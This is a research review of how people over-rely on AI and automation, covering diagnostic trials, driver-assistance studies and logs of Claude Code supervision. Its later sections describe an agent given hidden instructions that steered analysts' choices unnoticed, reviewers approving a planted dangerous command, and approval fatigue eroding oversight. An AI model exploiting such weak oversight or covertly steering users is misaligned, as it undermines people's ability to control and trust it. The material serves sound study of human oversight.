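Most of these experiments involved one person and one machine. In 2022 O'Neill and colleagues reviewed 76 articles on human–autonomy teams, in which people and software agents have separate roles but depend on one another. All 76 used simulations, and 57 involved military or emergency work. All-human teams almost always outperformed mixed teams.

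Communication may be part of the reason. People working with other people exchanged about twice as many messages as those working with an agent. They also volunteered more updates and had to repeat fewer requests for information. The number of messages is a poor guide to quality, though, and one study linked more messages to worse performance. Anticipating what a teammate needs to know was associated with better performance and better awareness of the situation. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of work on remote control, similarly attributes weak coordination in teams of people and agents to agents that fail to anticipate their teammates' needs, especially when something unexpected happens.

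The agents in O'Neill and colleagues' review predate today's language models, which converse far better. Newer research is hard to combine. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, found 104 empirical studies published between 2015 and 2025, but describe the evidence as scattered across fields and research traditions.

In some team experiments, a hidden person plays the part of the machine, which researchers call the Wizard of Oz method. O'Neill and colleagues describe this method, but when they break down the studies by type of communication, they don't separate those that used a hidden person from those that used working software. Of two experiments published in 2026, one used a hidden person and the other a real model.

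*When robots reshape teams* put two participants on a search-and-rescue team with a navigator, which was either a robot or a person working for the researchers. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot and played recorded suggestions, and both kinds of navigator gave advice only when asked. This kept the information the same, so the experiment could test how people react to a robot teammate, but not what happens when a robot misunderstands a request or fails to volunteer something important.

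The experiment with a real model, Everett, Bunning and colleagues' *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, revealed a problem that a script would have hidden. Seventy clinicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, which was supposed to analyse each case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had entered them first, but only 3% when the model went first. The clinicians' opinions seem to have influenced the model's answers. Telling a machine what one thinks can therefore make its agreement less informative, and a clinician who treats that agreement as independent evidence will make the same double-counting error as the radiologists.

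## Randomised trials with doctors and data analysts

Expertise could protect people from over-reliance by giving them grounds to doubt a machine. Most of the laboratory participants lacked those grounds. The radiologists had them, but gave a good AI too little weight.

Some research on professionals is discouraging. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professional mammogram readers worked with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled were significantly worse at finding difficult cancers with the tool. Six is a small group, and if the researchers picked them by their unaided scores in the same study, regression to the mean may explain some of the decline. In another study, estate agents valued properties from listings whose prices researchers had manipulated. The prices influenced the agents as much as they influenced undergraduates, but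 the agents largely denied being influenced.

In a July 2026 study in *PLOS Digital Health*, doctors were also no better than lay people at spotting an AI's errors, according to Digital Health Insights. The AI misclassified how well patients would respond to a treatment, and the doctors could have discovered this from the results. But the patients were fictitious, so medical knowledge may have been of little use.

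### Wrong advice on three cases out of six

From June to August 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can and can't do, and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from the language model ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual references. Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

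Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. They assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. A second score covered only the physician's first-choice diagnosis. According to MedPath, a site that copies trial registrations, the best diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable alternative 9 and a wrong one 0.

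| Score | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Simple difference | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

Random assignment rarely produces two perfectly matched groups of 22. The adjusted difference is a statistical model's estimate of how far apart the groups would have been if they had matched on the other factors in the model. The adjustment widened the gap in reasoning scores from 11.6 to 14.0 points, which suggests that the group with the errors started with a slight advantage, but both figures support the same conclusion.

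These figures also understate the harm from a single piece of wrong advice, because they average over all six cases. If the errors in three cases had no effect on the other three, the simple gap on the flawed cases was about 23 points for reasoning and 29 for the first-choice diagnosis. Physicians would still have earned about 62% of the first-choice marks on the flawed cases, so they were far from accepting all the wrong advice. The assumption may be wrong, because a physician who caught one error might then have doubted good advice and lost marks on another case.

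The trial shows that physicians can still be vulnerable to AI errors after taking a course on AI. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't establish whether it helped.

### Would a colleague's mistake do as much harm?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information from any source harms diagnostic reasoning. A misleading note from a colleague or an error in a textbook might have lowered the scores just as much. If so, the trial shows that doctors are vulnerable to bad information, but not that they are especially vulnerable when it comes from a machine.

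A control group that received the same errors from a human source would settle this. The researchers would give everyone identically worded advice, tell some physicians that it came from an AI and others that it came from a colleague, and vary whether it was right. Then

harm specific to AI = (score with right AI advice − score with wrong AI advice) − (score with right human advice − score with wrong human advice)

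Suppose wrong advice lowers scores by 12 points when physicians think it comes from an AI and by 10 when they think it comes from a colleague. Then only 2 points of the harm are specific to AI. Another group given no advice would show whether a flawed AI is worse than no AI.

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) had already come close to this design. Physicians diagnosed chest X-rays with advice that was sometimes inaccurate. Human experts had written all of it, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the diagnoses significantly less accurate whichever label it carried, which supports the objection. But the experiment tested only the effect of believing that the advice came from an AI, and a real language model may also persuade people through its fluency or level of detail.

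In other work, labelling advice as AI has made experts defer to it less. *Humans Monitoring AI* (Parker, 2026) describes an experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos in which education experts graded students' work with identical recommendations. Some were told the recommendations came from an algorithm, others that they came from a human grader. Those who thought they were checking an algorithm intervened more when its grades seemed too harsh.

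There is better evidence that bad AI advice can be worse than none. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a study in which predictions from a systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy from a baseline of 73% to 61.7%. Explaining the predictions raised accuracy to 63.9%, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

The objection weakens Qazi's explanation more than the safety warning. Accepting a machine's wrong output is over-reliance, whether or not a colleague would have been equally persuasive. But the explanation affects the choice of remedy. If wrong suggestions do this much harm whatever their source, teaching doctors about weaknesses specific to AI will help less than reducing its errors. A faulty model can also give the same bad advice to thousands of doctors, many more than a mistaken colleague could advise.

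### An AI that gradually fails

The AI in Qazi's trial was wrong on particular cases, but an AI's overall reliability can also decline. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, tested whether doctors would notice such a decline. Neely (2026) summarises the trial in *A human in the loop is not a control*. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help while the researchers lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and zero. In the last block, the researchers also mismatched the audio and visual cues.

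The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% at the start to about 58% in the last block. They seem to have relied on the AI too little at the start, when it was right 90% of the time, and too much in the last block, when it was always wrong. At the start they would have scored higher by accepting every answer, and they must have erred on at least a tenth of the cases that the AI got right. In the last block they were wrong on about 42% of cases, which is an upper limit on how often they followed the AI, since some of those mistakes may have been their own.

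Only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly. This is less surprising than it sounds. A doctor who never learns the true diagnosis can detect a failing AI only by comparing its answers with their own impressions. Suppose there are two possible answers, the doctor alone would be right with probability *s*, the AI is right with probability *r*, and their errors are unrelated. They then agree with probability

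*s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *r*)

| Doctor's own accuracy | Agreement when the AI is 90% reliable | 60% reliable | 50% reliable | 0% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 52% | 50% | 40% |
| 75% | 70% | 55% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 82% | 58% | 50% | 10% |

If the AI fails completely, a doctor who is 90% accurate will see it go from almost always agreeing with them to almost never agreeing. A doctor who is 60% accurate will see agreement fall from 12 cases in 20 to about 8, which could easily pass for a run of difficult patients. In this calculation, expertise protects people only if it is skill at the task in question. A senior doctor who seldom listens to hearts would have little to compare the AI with. In the trial, 38% of the participants were still in training.

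An organisation that pools its records can detect much smaller changes. Over 5,000 cases, chance would move the agreement rate by about 1.4 percentage points either way, so a drop from 58% to 52% would be obvious. The researchers recommend this kind of monitoring. Neely, who writes about AI governance, adds that companies should insert known errors into the work and measure how many their reviewers catch.

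### Deciding first, or seeing the machine's confidence

Some of the physicians had to form their own view of each heart sound before seeing the AI's answer, a requirement that had reduced over-reliance among volunteers choosing ingredients for meals. It did not improve the physicians' performance. In the last block, those who had to do this were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With so few physicians, chance may explain some of this gap.

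Deciding before seeing the AI's answer can backfire if there are only two possible answers and the AI is always wrong, because the AI's answer will then match a doctor's only when the doctor is wrong too. Deciding first also gives doctors no new information. It helps them keep to their own judgement, which may be poor if the sounds are hard to classify.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy that does add information. Their randomised trial, posted in June, had 72 AI-trained physicians evaluate six written cases. According to the trial-listing site DecenTrialz, the nudge gives physicians a baseline figure for the model's accuracy and a colour-coded signal of its confidence in each case. The nudge is meant to make physicians' reliance more selective.

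Suppose a model is right in 85 of 100 cases. It marks 80 of its answers green, of which 4 are wrong, and 20 red, of which 11 are wrong. A doctor who has time to check only 20 answers thoroughly can catch 11 of the 15 errors by checking the red ones. If the colours were unrelated to accuracy, checking 20 answers would catch only 3 errors on average. Live confidence helped pilots more than an overall reliability figure did, but comparing physicians given the whole nudge with physicians given none of it wouldn't show how much each part contributes.

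The nudge depends on how well the AI's confidence tracks its errors. With an AI that failed as completely as the one in the heart-sound trial, the colours would help only if the fault also lowered its confidence. Having the doctor decide first avoids this weakness, but it fails when the doctor can't do the task well alone.

### Analysts and a secret coin flip

The researchers in these medical trials knew which advice was wrong, but many professional decisions have more than one defensible answer. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), a study for the AI company Anthropic, tested whether an AI agent would sway experts making such decisions. The 50 participants, all practitioners of causal inference (the statistics of estimating what causes what), each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

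The data concerned a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. The analysts had to estimate the service's effect and recommend either offering it to every farm or discontinuing it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the choices they faced on the way:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield per dollar of operating cost
- whether to compare farms' levels of productivity, with statistical adjustments, or their changes over time
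- whether to assess the effect for the whole membership or only for the farms that had enrolled
- whether large producers should count for more than small ones

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, the agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly favoured the other option. Nobody suspected that the agent's position had been set in advance.

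The analysts took the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The paper also reports this as an effect of 72 percentage points. If about 86% choose an option when the agent favours it and about 14% choose it when the agent favours the alternative, the coin flip has changed the share choosing it by 72 points.

In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, so it was often supplying a first opinion rather than changing an existing one. But when analysts had already taken a position and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. In 39% of all decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about the alternatives.

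Neither more experience, better education nor lower trust in AI reliably protected the analysts, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. A group of 50 is too small to rule out a modest benefit from experience, and KIberblick reports that almost a third of the participants had worked in analysis for two years at most. They were experts in the method but new to farming, and someone who knew agriculture might have had firmer views on how to measure a farm's productivity.

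### Influence without error

Both options were defensible, so the 86% is not a rate of over-reliance. The coin flip only determined which option the agent argued for, so an analyst who followed the agent every time may have made no mistakes. An analyst who was indifferent between the two options also had no reason to resist a suggestion. The study therefore can't show whether anyone's trust was well calibrated.

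The choices could still affect the outcome. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. If the service raised yields per hectare by 6% and operating costs per hectare by 4%, yield per dollar would rise by only about 2%. The service would then meet the board's target on yield per hectare but miss it on yield per dollar, even though all the calculations were correct. Turner worries that an analysis can look sound while depending on judgement calls that its author barely considered.

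The final recommendation was a fifth decision with its own coin flip, but the agent's preference had less effect here. It shifted recommendations by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis (*p* = 0.069). The agent may have influenced recommendations more through the earlier choices. In an analysis the researchers had not preregistered, the four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

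The researchers came closer to measuring error when they checked whether analysts made a recommendation that conflicted with their own estimate of the service's effect. Analysts made such a recommendation 23 points more often when the agent argued for it, but this difference was not significant either (*p* = 0.110).

Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The rest may not have been hiding anything, since people asked to justify a method usually give their reasons without saying where they found them, and good arguments may have convinced them. But a manager who reads the explanation can't tell that the analyst's judgement is largely the agent's, and may count it as a second opinion. Asking the analysts wouldn't necessarily help, because more than half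 rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

Avoiding the agent would have been a poor solution. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of analyses done without it had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with the agent. All 50 people in the trial had access to the agent, so this comparison was not randomised, and other differences between the analysts may have contributed to the results.

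In ordinary use, without hidden instructions, the agent still has preferences. It chose the same five options in 91% of such runs. Ten teams using it might therefore reach the same conclusion and take their agreement as strong confirmation, even though they had all inherited the agent's choices. The researchers suggest that agents should present the best case for each option or ask for the user's view first. Presenting the case for each option seems safer, because deciding first helped the doctors little and the analysts often gave up positions they had already taken.

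### Realistic tools, artificial errors

The participants in these trials were professionals, and some trials used ChatGPT-4o or Claude Code, which people use at work. Qazi's physicians could also ignore the AI, as they could in practice. Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute the differences to the advice. However, to control the trials this way, the researchers had to create the errors or preferences themselves.

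Half of the cases in Qazi's first trial contained a deliberate error, a far higher rate than for most real errors. If wrong advice lowers the reasoning score on a case by 23 points, but only one case in 20 has wrong advice, the average loss across all cases is just over 1 point. Good advice on the other 19 could easily make up for that. But doctors who rarely see errors might check less and lose more than 23 points when one occurs.

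Errors that researchers write may also be easier or harder to spot than a model's own. A model tends to fail on cases that are difficult for it, and these may be difficult for the doctor too, whereas researchers can put an error into any case. In the heart-sound trial, the failure was much more abrupt than most real ones, which should have made it easier to notice.

Nobody's health or farm depended on the answers, and commentators disagree about how this affects the results. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, suggests that people are easier to influence on tasks that matter less to them, and describes the analysts' task as relatively low-stakes. Neely expects workers who approve an agent's output fifty times a day to be easier to influence than the physicians, because the physicians at least knew that they were in an experiment. Both could be right,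 since a surgeon with one patient has more reason to check an answer than a claims assessor with a queue.

Researchers can't ethically settle this by giving doctors wrong advice about real patients. They can study a tool in a working clinic. *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (Kim, 2026) reports on a study in Nairobi in which medical staff used an AI to check their work. The stakes in a clinic are real, but researchers have to wait for the tool to make mistakes and then work out which outputs were wrong.

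## Records of people using deployed systems

Medical records, software logs and video from cameras in cars cover weeks or months of ordinary use, so researchers can see whether reliance changes as people get used to a system. These records usually show what people did, but not whether the system was right at the time.

### A month with a partly automated car

Partial driving automation keeps a car in its lane and slows it for traffic ahead, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In a series of studies, the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent volunteers camera-equipped cars for about four weeks and analysed the recordings with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit.

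*Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (IIHS, 2020) describes ten people who drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system. After a month, they were more than three times as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These are the corrected figures. After publication, IIHS found mistakes in the video coding, recoded the Volvo footage and left out ten other drivers who had used a different car.

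In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) applied the same analysis to 29 Volvo drivers, whom they split into three groups because Volvo had updated the software twice during the study. The percentages in the table come from an earlier version of the paper, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), and cover all highway driving, with or without automation. Distracting tasks include using a phone, eating, grooming and operating the car's screen.

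| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Software | Original | More continuous steering | More continuous steering, stronger warnings |
| Distraction with Pilot Assist | Rose in the second two weeks | Rose in the second two weeks | High throughout |
| Highway time spent on distracting tasks | 13% | 12% | 23% |
| Highway time with both hands off the wheel | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

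By the second half of the month, drivers were more likely to be distracted or hands-free with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. Hands-free driving was rare, though, so even a large relative increase could add little time. For someone who starts at 0.1% of the time, a 17-fold increase adds about a minute per hour. Distraction took up far more time. Group C spent more than 30% of its time with Pilot Assist, or over 18 minutes per hour, on distracting tasks, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

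Group C had the strongest warnings and the most distraction, but the warnings may not have caused the distraction. The researchers recruited this group differently, to find people who did a lot of highway driving, and also trained it differently. Groups A and B heard mainly about what the system could and couldn't do, while group C heard about its benefits and watched a researcher use it. With only nine drivers, one or two heavy phone users could also account for much of the difference.

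Drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on, which makes the comparison with manual driving hard to interpret. Someone who already planned to eat a sandwich may turn it on first, using the automation as an opportunity to eat. The rise within groups A and B is better evidence that people adapt, although they may have adapted partly by learning to save such tasks for when the system was on.

### Learning how long a reminder can wait

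Carmakers try to limit distraction with reminders. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how 14 people new to partial automation responded to these reminders during a month with a Tesla Model 3. A sensor detected whether the driver was applying a slight turning force to the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, the car's Autopilot system flashed a message on the screen. If the driver still did not respond, Autopilot added sounds, then slowed the car and locked the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip.

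The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first message, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Drivers got better at responding to reminders before the sounds began, but they were not paying more attention. In the seconds around the reminders, they looked away from the road more in week 4 than in week 1 and spent more time on other activities. They also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a reminder ended.

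The 26% rise in first-stage reminders understates the increase in hands-off driving, because most reminders in week 1 were false alarms in which the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it. If the percentages in the table apply to all first-stage reminders, those given to drivers with both hands off the wheel more than tripled, from about 52 to about 189 per 1,000 miles.

The drivers understood how the reminders worked, which is different from knowing when Autopilot might fail. IIHS president David Harkey made a similar point when the results came out, saying that people who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds will do that. A stricter sensor would help only if drivers had to watch the road to meet its requirements.

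The fall in lockouts is weaker evidence because one driver had 12 of the 16. Mueller and colleagues examined only the periods around reminders, so they could not measure distraction over whole trips. In about a third of the cases that ended at the first message, they couldn't tell where the driver was looking, often because of darkness or sunglasses.

At the time, Autopilot did not use the driver-facing camera to monitor drivers. More recent reports suggest that some drivers still rely on Tesla's systems to an extreme degree. In September 2026, Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) cited an NBC News count of 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The videos can't show how common this is, because people post striking clips and some may be staged.

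Other drivers use automation to make up for their own limitations. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* summarises a New York Times report that quotes a 72-year-old Tesla owner who struggles to see at night. She says her car kept her from hitting a pedestrian. Such drivers may benefit the most from the system, but they are also the least able to notice its failures.

None of these studies measured whether the extra distraction led to crashes. IIHS (2024) found little evidence in crash and insurance records that partial automation prevents crashes. The systems may do little for safety, or they may prevent some crashes while distraction causes others. It is hard to tell which from crash records, because police reports undercount phone use (IIHS, *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes*).

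### Pilots and the automatic pull-up

Fighter pilots had more reason than these drivers to be wary of automation, because theirs could take over the controls. In 2014 the US Air Force began equipping F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. It compares the jet's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. A needless pull-up could be dangerous in close formation or in combat, so the system waits until the last moment, when a pilot aware of the ground would normally have acted already.

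Joseph Lyons and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended on the system not intervening needlessly, on its manoeuvre resembling a pilot's, and on tests and training that demonstrated its reliability.

Nhut Ho and colleagues then interviewed operational F-16 pilots for a long-term field study, and published the first year's results in 2017. Pilots generally trusted the system, and their trust developed as it performed reliably and saved lives. They remained somewhat sceptical, and tended to attribute faults to hardware rather than to the system's design. They also didn't think that triggering the system would harm a pilot's reputation, a concern that might have led them to resist it.

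This fits the theory that trust follows performance, but interviews show only what pilots said about their trust, not how often anyone switched the system off or whether doing so was a mistake. A full record of activations might also be less persuasive than reports of lives saved.

The interviews also raised the possibility of over-reliance. Ho and colleagues found that a display cue that a pull-up was approaching could change how pilots flew. The cue warns pilots who have drifted too low, but it also shows other pilots how much margin they have left, which lets them fly closer to the limit. The Tesla drivers did something similar with their reminders.

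### A stethoscope that doctors seldom used

The F-16 system requires no effort from the pilot once it is on, but a doctor with an AI stethoscope has to pick it up, record the patient's heart and deal with the result. TRICORDER, a trial of one in British general practice, shows how much this effort can matter. The stethoscope takes a 15-second recording of the heart's sounds and electrical activity, and three algorithms check it for signs of heart failure, valve disease and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm.

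Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope*, randomly assigned 205 practices, with more than 1.5 million registered patients, either to receive the stethoscopes and training (96 practices) or to carry on as usual (109). After a year, the stethoscopes had not significantly increased detection of heart failure. The rate of new diagnoses in the practices that received them was 0.94 times the rate in the others (95% interval 0.86 to 1.02).

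Patients whom doctors did examine with the device had nearly twice as many new diagnoses of heart failure, and three times as many of irregular heart rhythms, as patients who were not examined with it, Medcalf reports in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*.

Use was low. The 972 clinicians who used the stethoscope recorded 12,725 examinations over the year, or about one a month each. These examinations covered at most 1.8% of the patients registered at those practices. Medcalf reports that use declined in some practices because the device added steps to appointments and was poorly integrated with electronic records. Neither problem is one of distrust, so persuading doctors that the algorithms are accurate would do little to solve them.

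Doctors chose whom to examine with the stethoscope, and they had good reason to choose patients who already seemed likely to have heart disease. The higher detection rate among those patients therefore doesn't establish that the device doubles detection, or that doctors only need to use it more. In a hypothetical practice where the device has no effect, 6% of patients with symptoms receive a diagnosis, compared with 1% of everyone else. If doctors there used the device mainly on patients with symptoms, it would still appear to raise detection.

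| | With symptoms | Without symptoms | New diagnoses | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examined with the device | 500 | 500 | 35 | 3.5% |
| Not examined with it | 500 | 8,500 | 115 | 1.3% |

The examined patients are diagnosed at nearly three times the rate of the others, even though the stethoscope had no effect. Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the records, and Kelshiker and colleagues describe the link between use and detection as independent of other factors. But no adjustment can account for what a doctor noticed and never wrote down, such as a patient's shortness of breath after walking in from the waiting room. Doctors who make the effort to use a new device may also be more thorough in other ways.

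Randomisation avoids this problem because practices with unusually sick patients or unusually diligent doctors were equally likely to end up with or without the stethoscopes. The comparison remains fair only if it includes everyone registered at the practices, whether or not a doctor examined them with the device.

That fair comparison tests the effect of giving practices the stethoscope, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if doctors used it regularly. If the device doubled detection in 1.8% of patients, who would otherwise have been diagnosed at the average rate, total diagnoses would rise by 1.8%. The trial's margin of error was about 8% in either direction, so it could not have distinguished this rise from no effect. But if the examined patients had been at five times the average risk, doubling their diagnoses would have raised the total by about 9%, which the trial's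 interval rules out.

The device may therefore have helped a few patients at ordinary risk, or doctors may have used it mostly on patients they would have diagnosed anyway. Randomly choosing which patients to examine with the stethoscope, in practices that routinely use it, would distinguish between these explanations.

### Programmers who stop approving each step

Records of AI agent use cover far more people than the driving studies do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyses how people supervise the coding agent Claude Code. At the time, the agent by default asked the user before each action, such as running a command or changing a file. Users could turn on full auto-approval, which let it work without asking.

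People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet interruptions also increased with experience. People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), while more experienced users did so in around 9%.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which the company takes as a sign of "active monitoring". People most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or correct it, in 32% of cases. In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

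Other explanations are possible, some of which the company acknowledges. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction no matter who is supervising. The default settings pushed new users towards approving each action, so some of the rise in auto-approval may just be due to people discovering the setting.

People who reach 750 sessions also differ from those who don't. The analysis covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so users who reached 750 sessions by publication five months later must have averaged about five a day. Users who distrusted the agent had probably given up long before reaching that many. If enthusiasts were keener on auto-approval from the start, its average use would rise with experience even if nobody changed their habits.

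Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it asked more often than people interrupted it. However, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

Across the other agents that companies build on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Complex tasks have more steps to approve, so less supervision of each step is understandable, but a mistake in a complex task may be harder to find afterwards.

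Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If the agent really improved that much, intervening less was appropriate, but Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests to carry out single actions but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval.

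Many people had stopped looking at some or all of the permission requests. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had created rules that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

An approval rate of 97% could be too low, even if it sounds careless. If one command in 1,000 were harmful, a reviewer who rejected every harmful command and nothing else would approve 99.9%. Like any rate of agreement, the figure doesn't show which requests people refused, and the logs don't record whether an approval was correct.

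The contrast with plans is more informative, though it doesn't prove that people read plans carefully. A plan can be safe and still not be what the user wanted, so users have more reasons to reject one. It also appears once, before the work starts, when changing direction is easy. A command is one of dozens, and judging it may require remembering what the agent did several steps earlier. This fits the experiments in which seeing an agent's plan and reasoning helped people who knew something the agent didn't.

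The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to find out whether people would stop a dangerous action. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

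This is an experiment rather than a record of ordinary use, and it avoids the main weakness of the logs because the right answer was known. The experiment planted only one command per person, so nobody was on guard because of an earlier one. With 1,053 people, the margin of error on the overall rate is about two percentage points.

It is less certain how well the result applies to ordinary programmers. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no project of their own to lose. Some may have understood the command and assumed it could do no harm there. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than a programmer working alone.

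The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue and agrees with laboratory findings that people monitor less closely when nothing seems to go wrong. The evidence would be stronger if the command had been shown to each tester at a random point. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to have passed 50 requests before seeing the command, they would have lowered the later figure even without any decline in attention.

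### Better supervisors or worn-out ones

Anthropic's February report suggests that people get better at supervising agents with practice. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue instead that "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's ironies of automation to AI agents but present no new data.

According to Mitchell and colleagues, the harm occurs over two periods. Within a session, a user has to pursue their own goal, follow a rapid stream of plans and actions, and decide whether each request is safe. After many harmless requests, the user stops paying close attention, which the researchers call "approval fatigue". Over months, people who delegate their work lose the skill to recognise a bad result, and beginners may never acquire it.

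*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) documents developers using shortcuts to cope with the volume. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and will often work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault, which is when a human reviewer would be most useful.

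The August test supports the part of the argument about fatigue within a session. It provides no evidence about loss of skill, which would take months to appear. Mitchell and colleagues base their claim about skill loss mainly on research on other uses of AI and on programmers' accounts of their own experience. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Even if that result holds up, writing an essay differs from supervising an agent.

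The rise in interruptions is not conclusive either, because people who switch to auto-approval give up the chance to refuse individual actions. If each turn contained five requests and a new user refused 3% of requests, about 14% of that user's turns would include a refusal, in addition to any interruptions. An experienced user who auto-approves everything and interrupts 9% of turns would then be stepping in less often overall. Experienced users' turns may also be longer, in which case a 9% rate could mean fewer interruptions for the same amount of work.

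Both accounts could be partly right. Someone who is tired of approving commands may turn on auto-approval and use the freed attention to follow the agent's progress, while someone else may turn it on and leave. The logs record the same setting for both, and an interruption shows only that the person was watching at that moment.

Mitchell and colleagues reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, whereas an agent asks permission to act, so the person has to keep track of a whole sequence of steps as it unfolds. This is a good reason to expect that adapting will be harder, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt. The Tesla drivers adapted within weeks, although not in the way the designers wanted.

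They also warn that the damage could spread from users to the agent. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate a system, tired users will reward confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to approve. The next version may then be harder to supervise. This is a conjecture, but it follows from measuring quality by approvals that users give without much thought.

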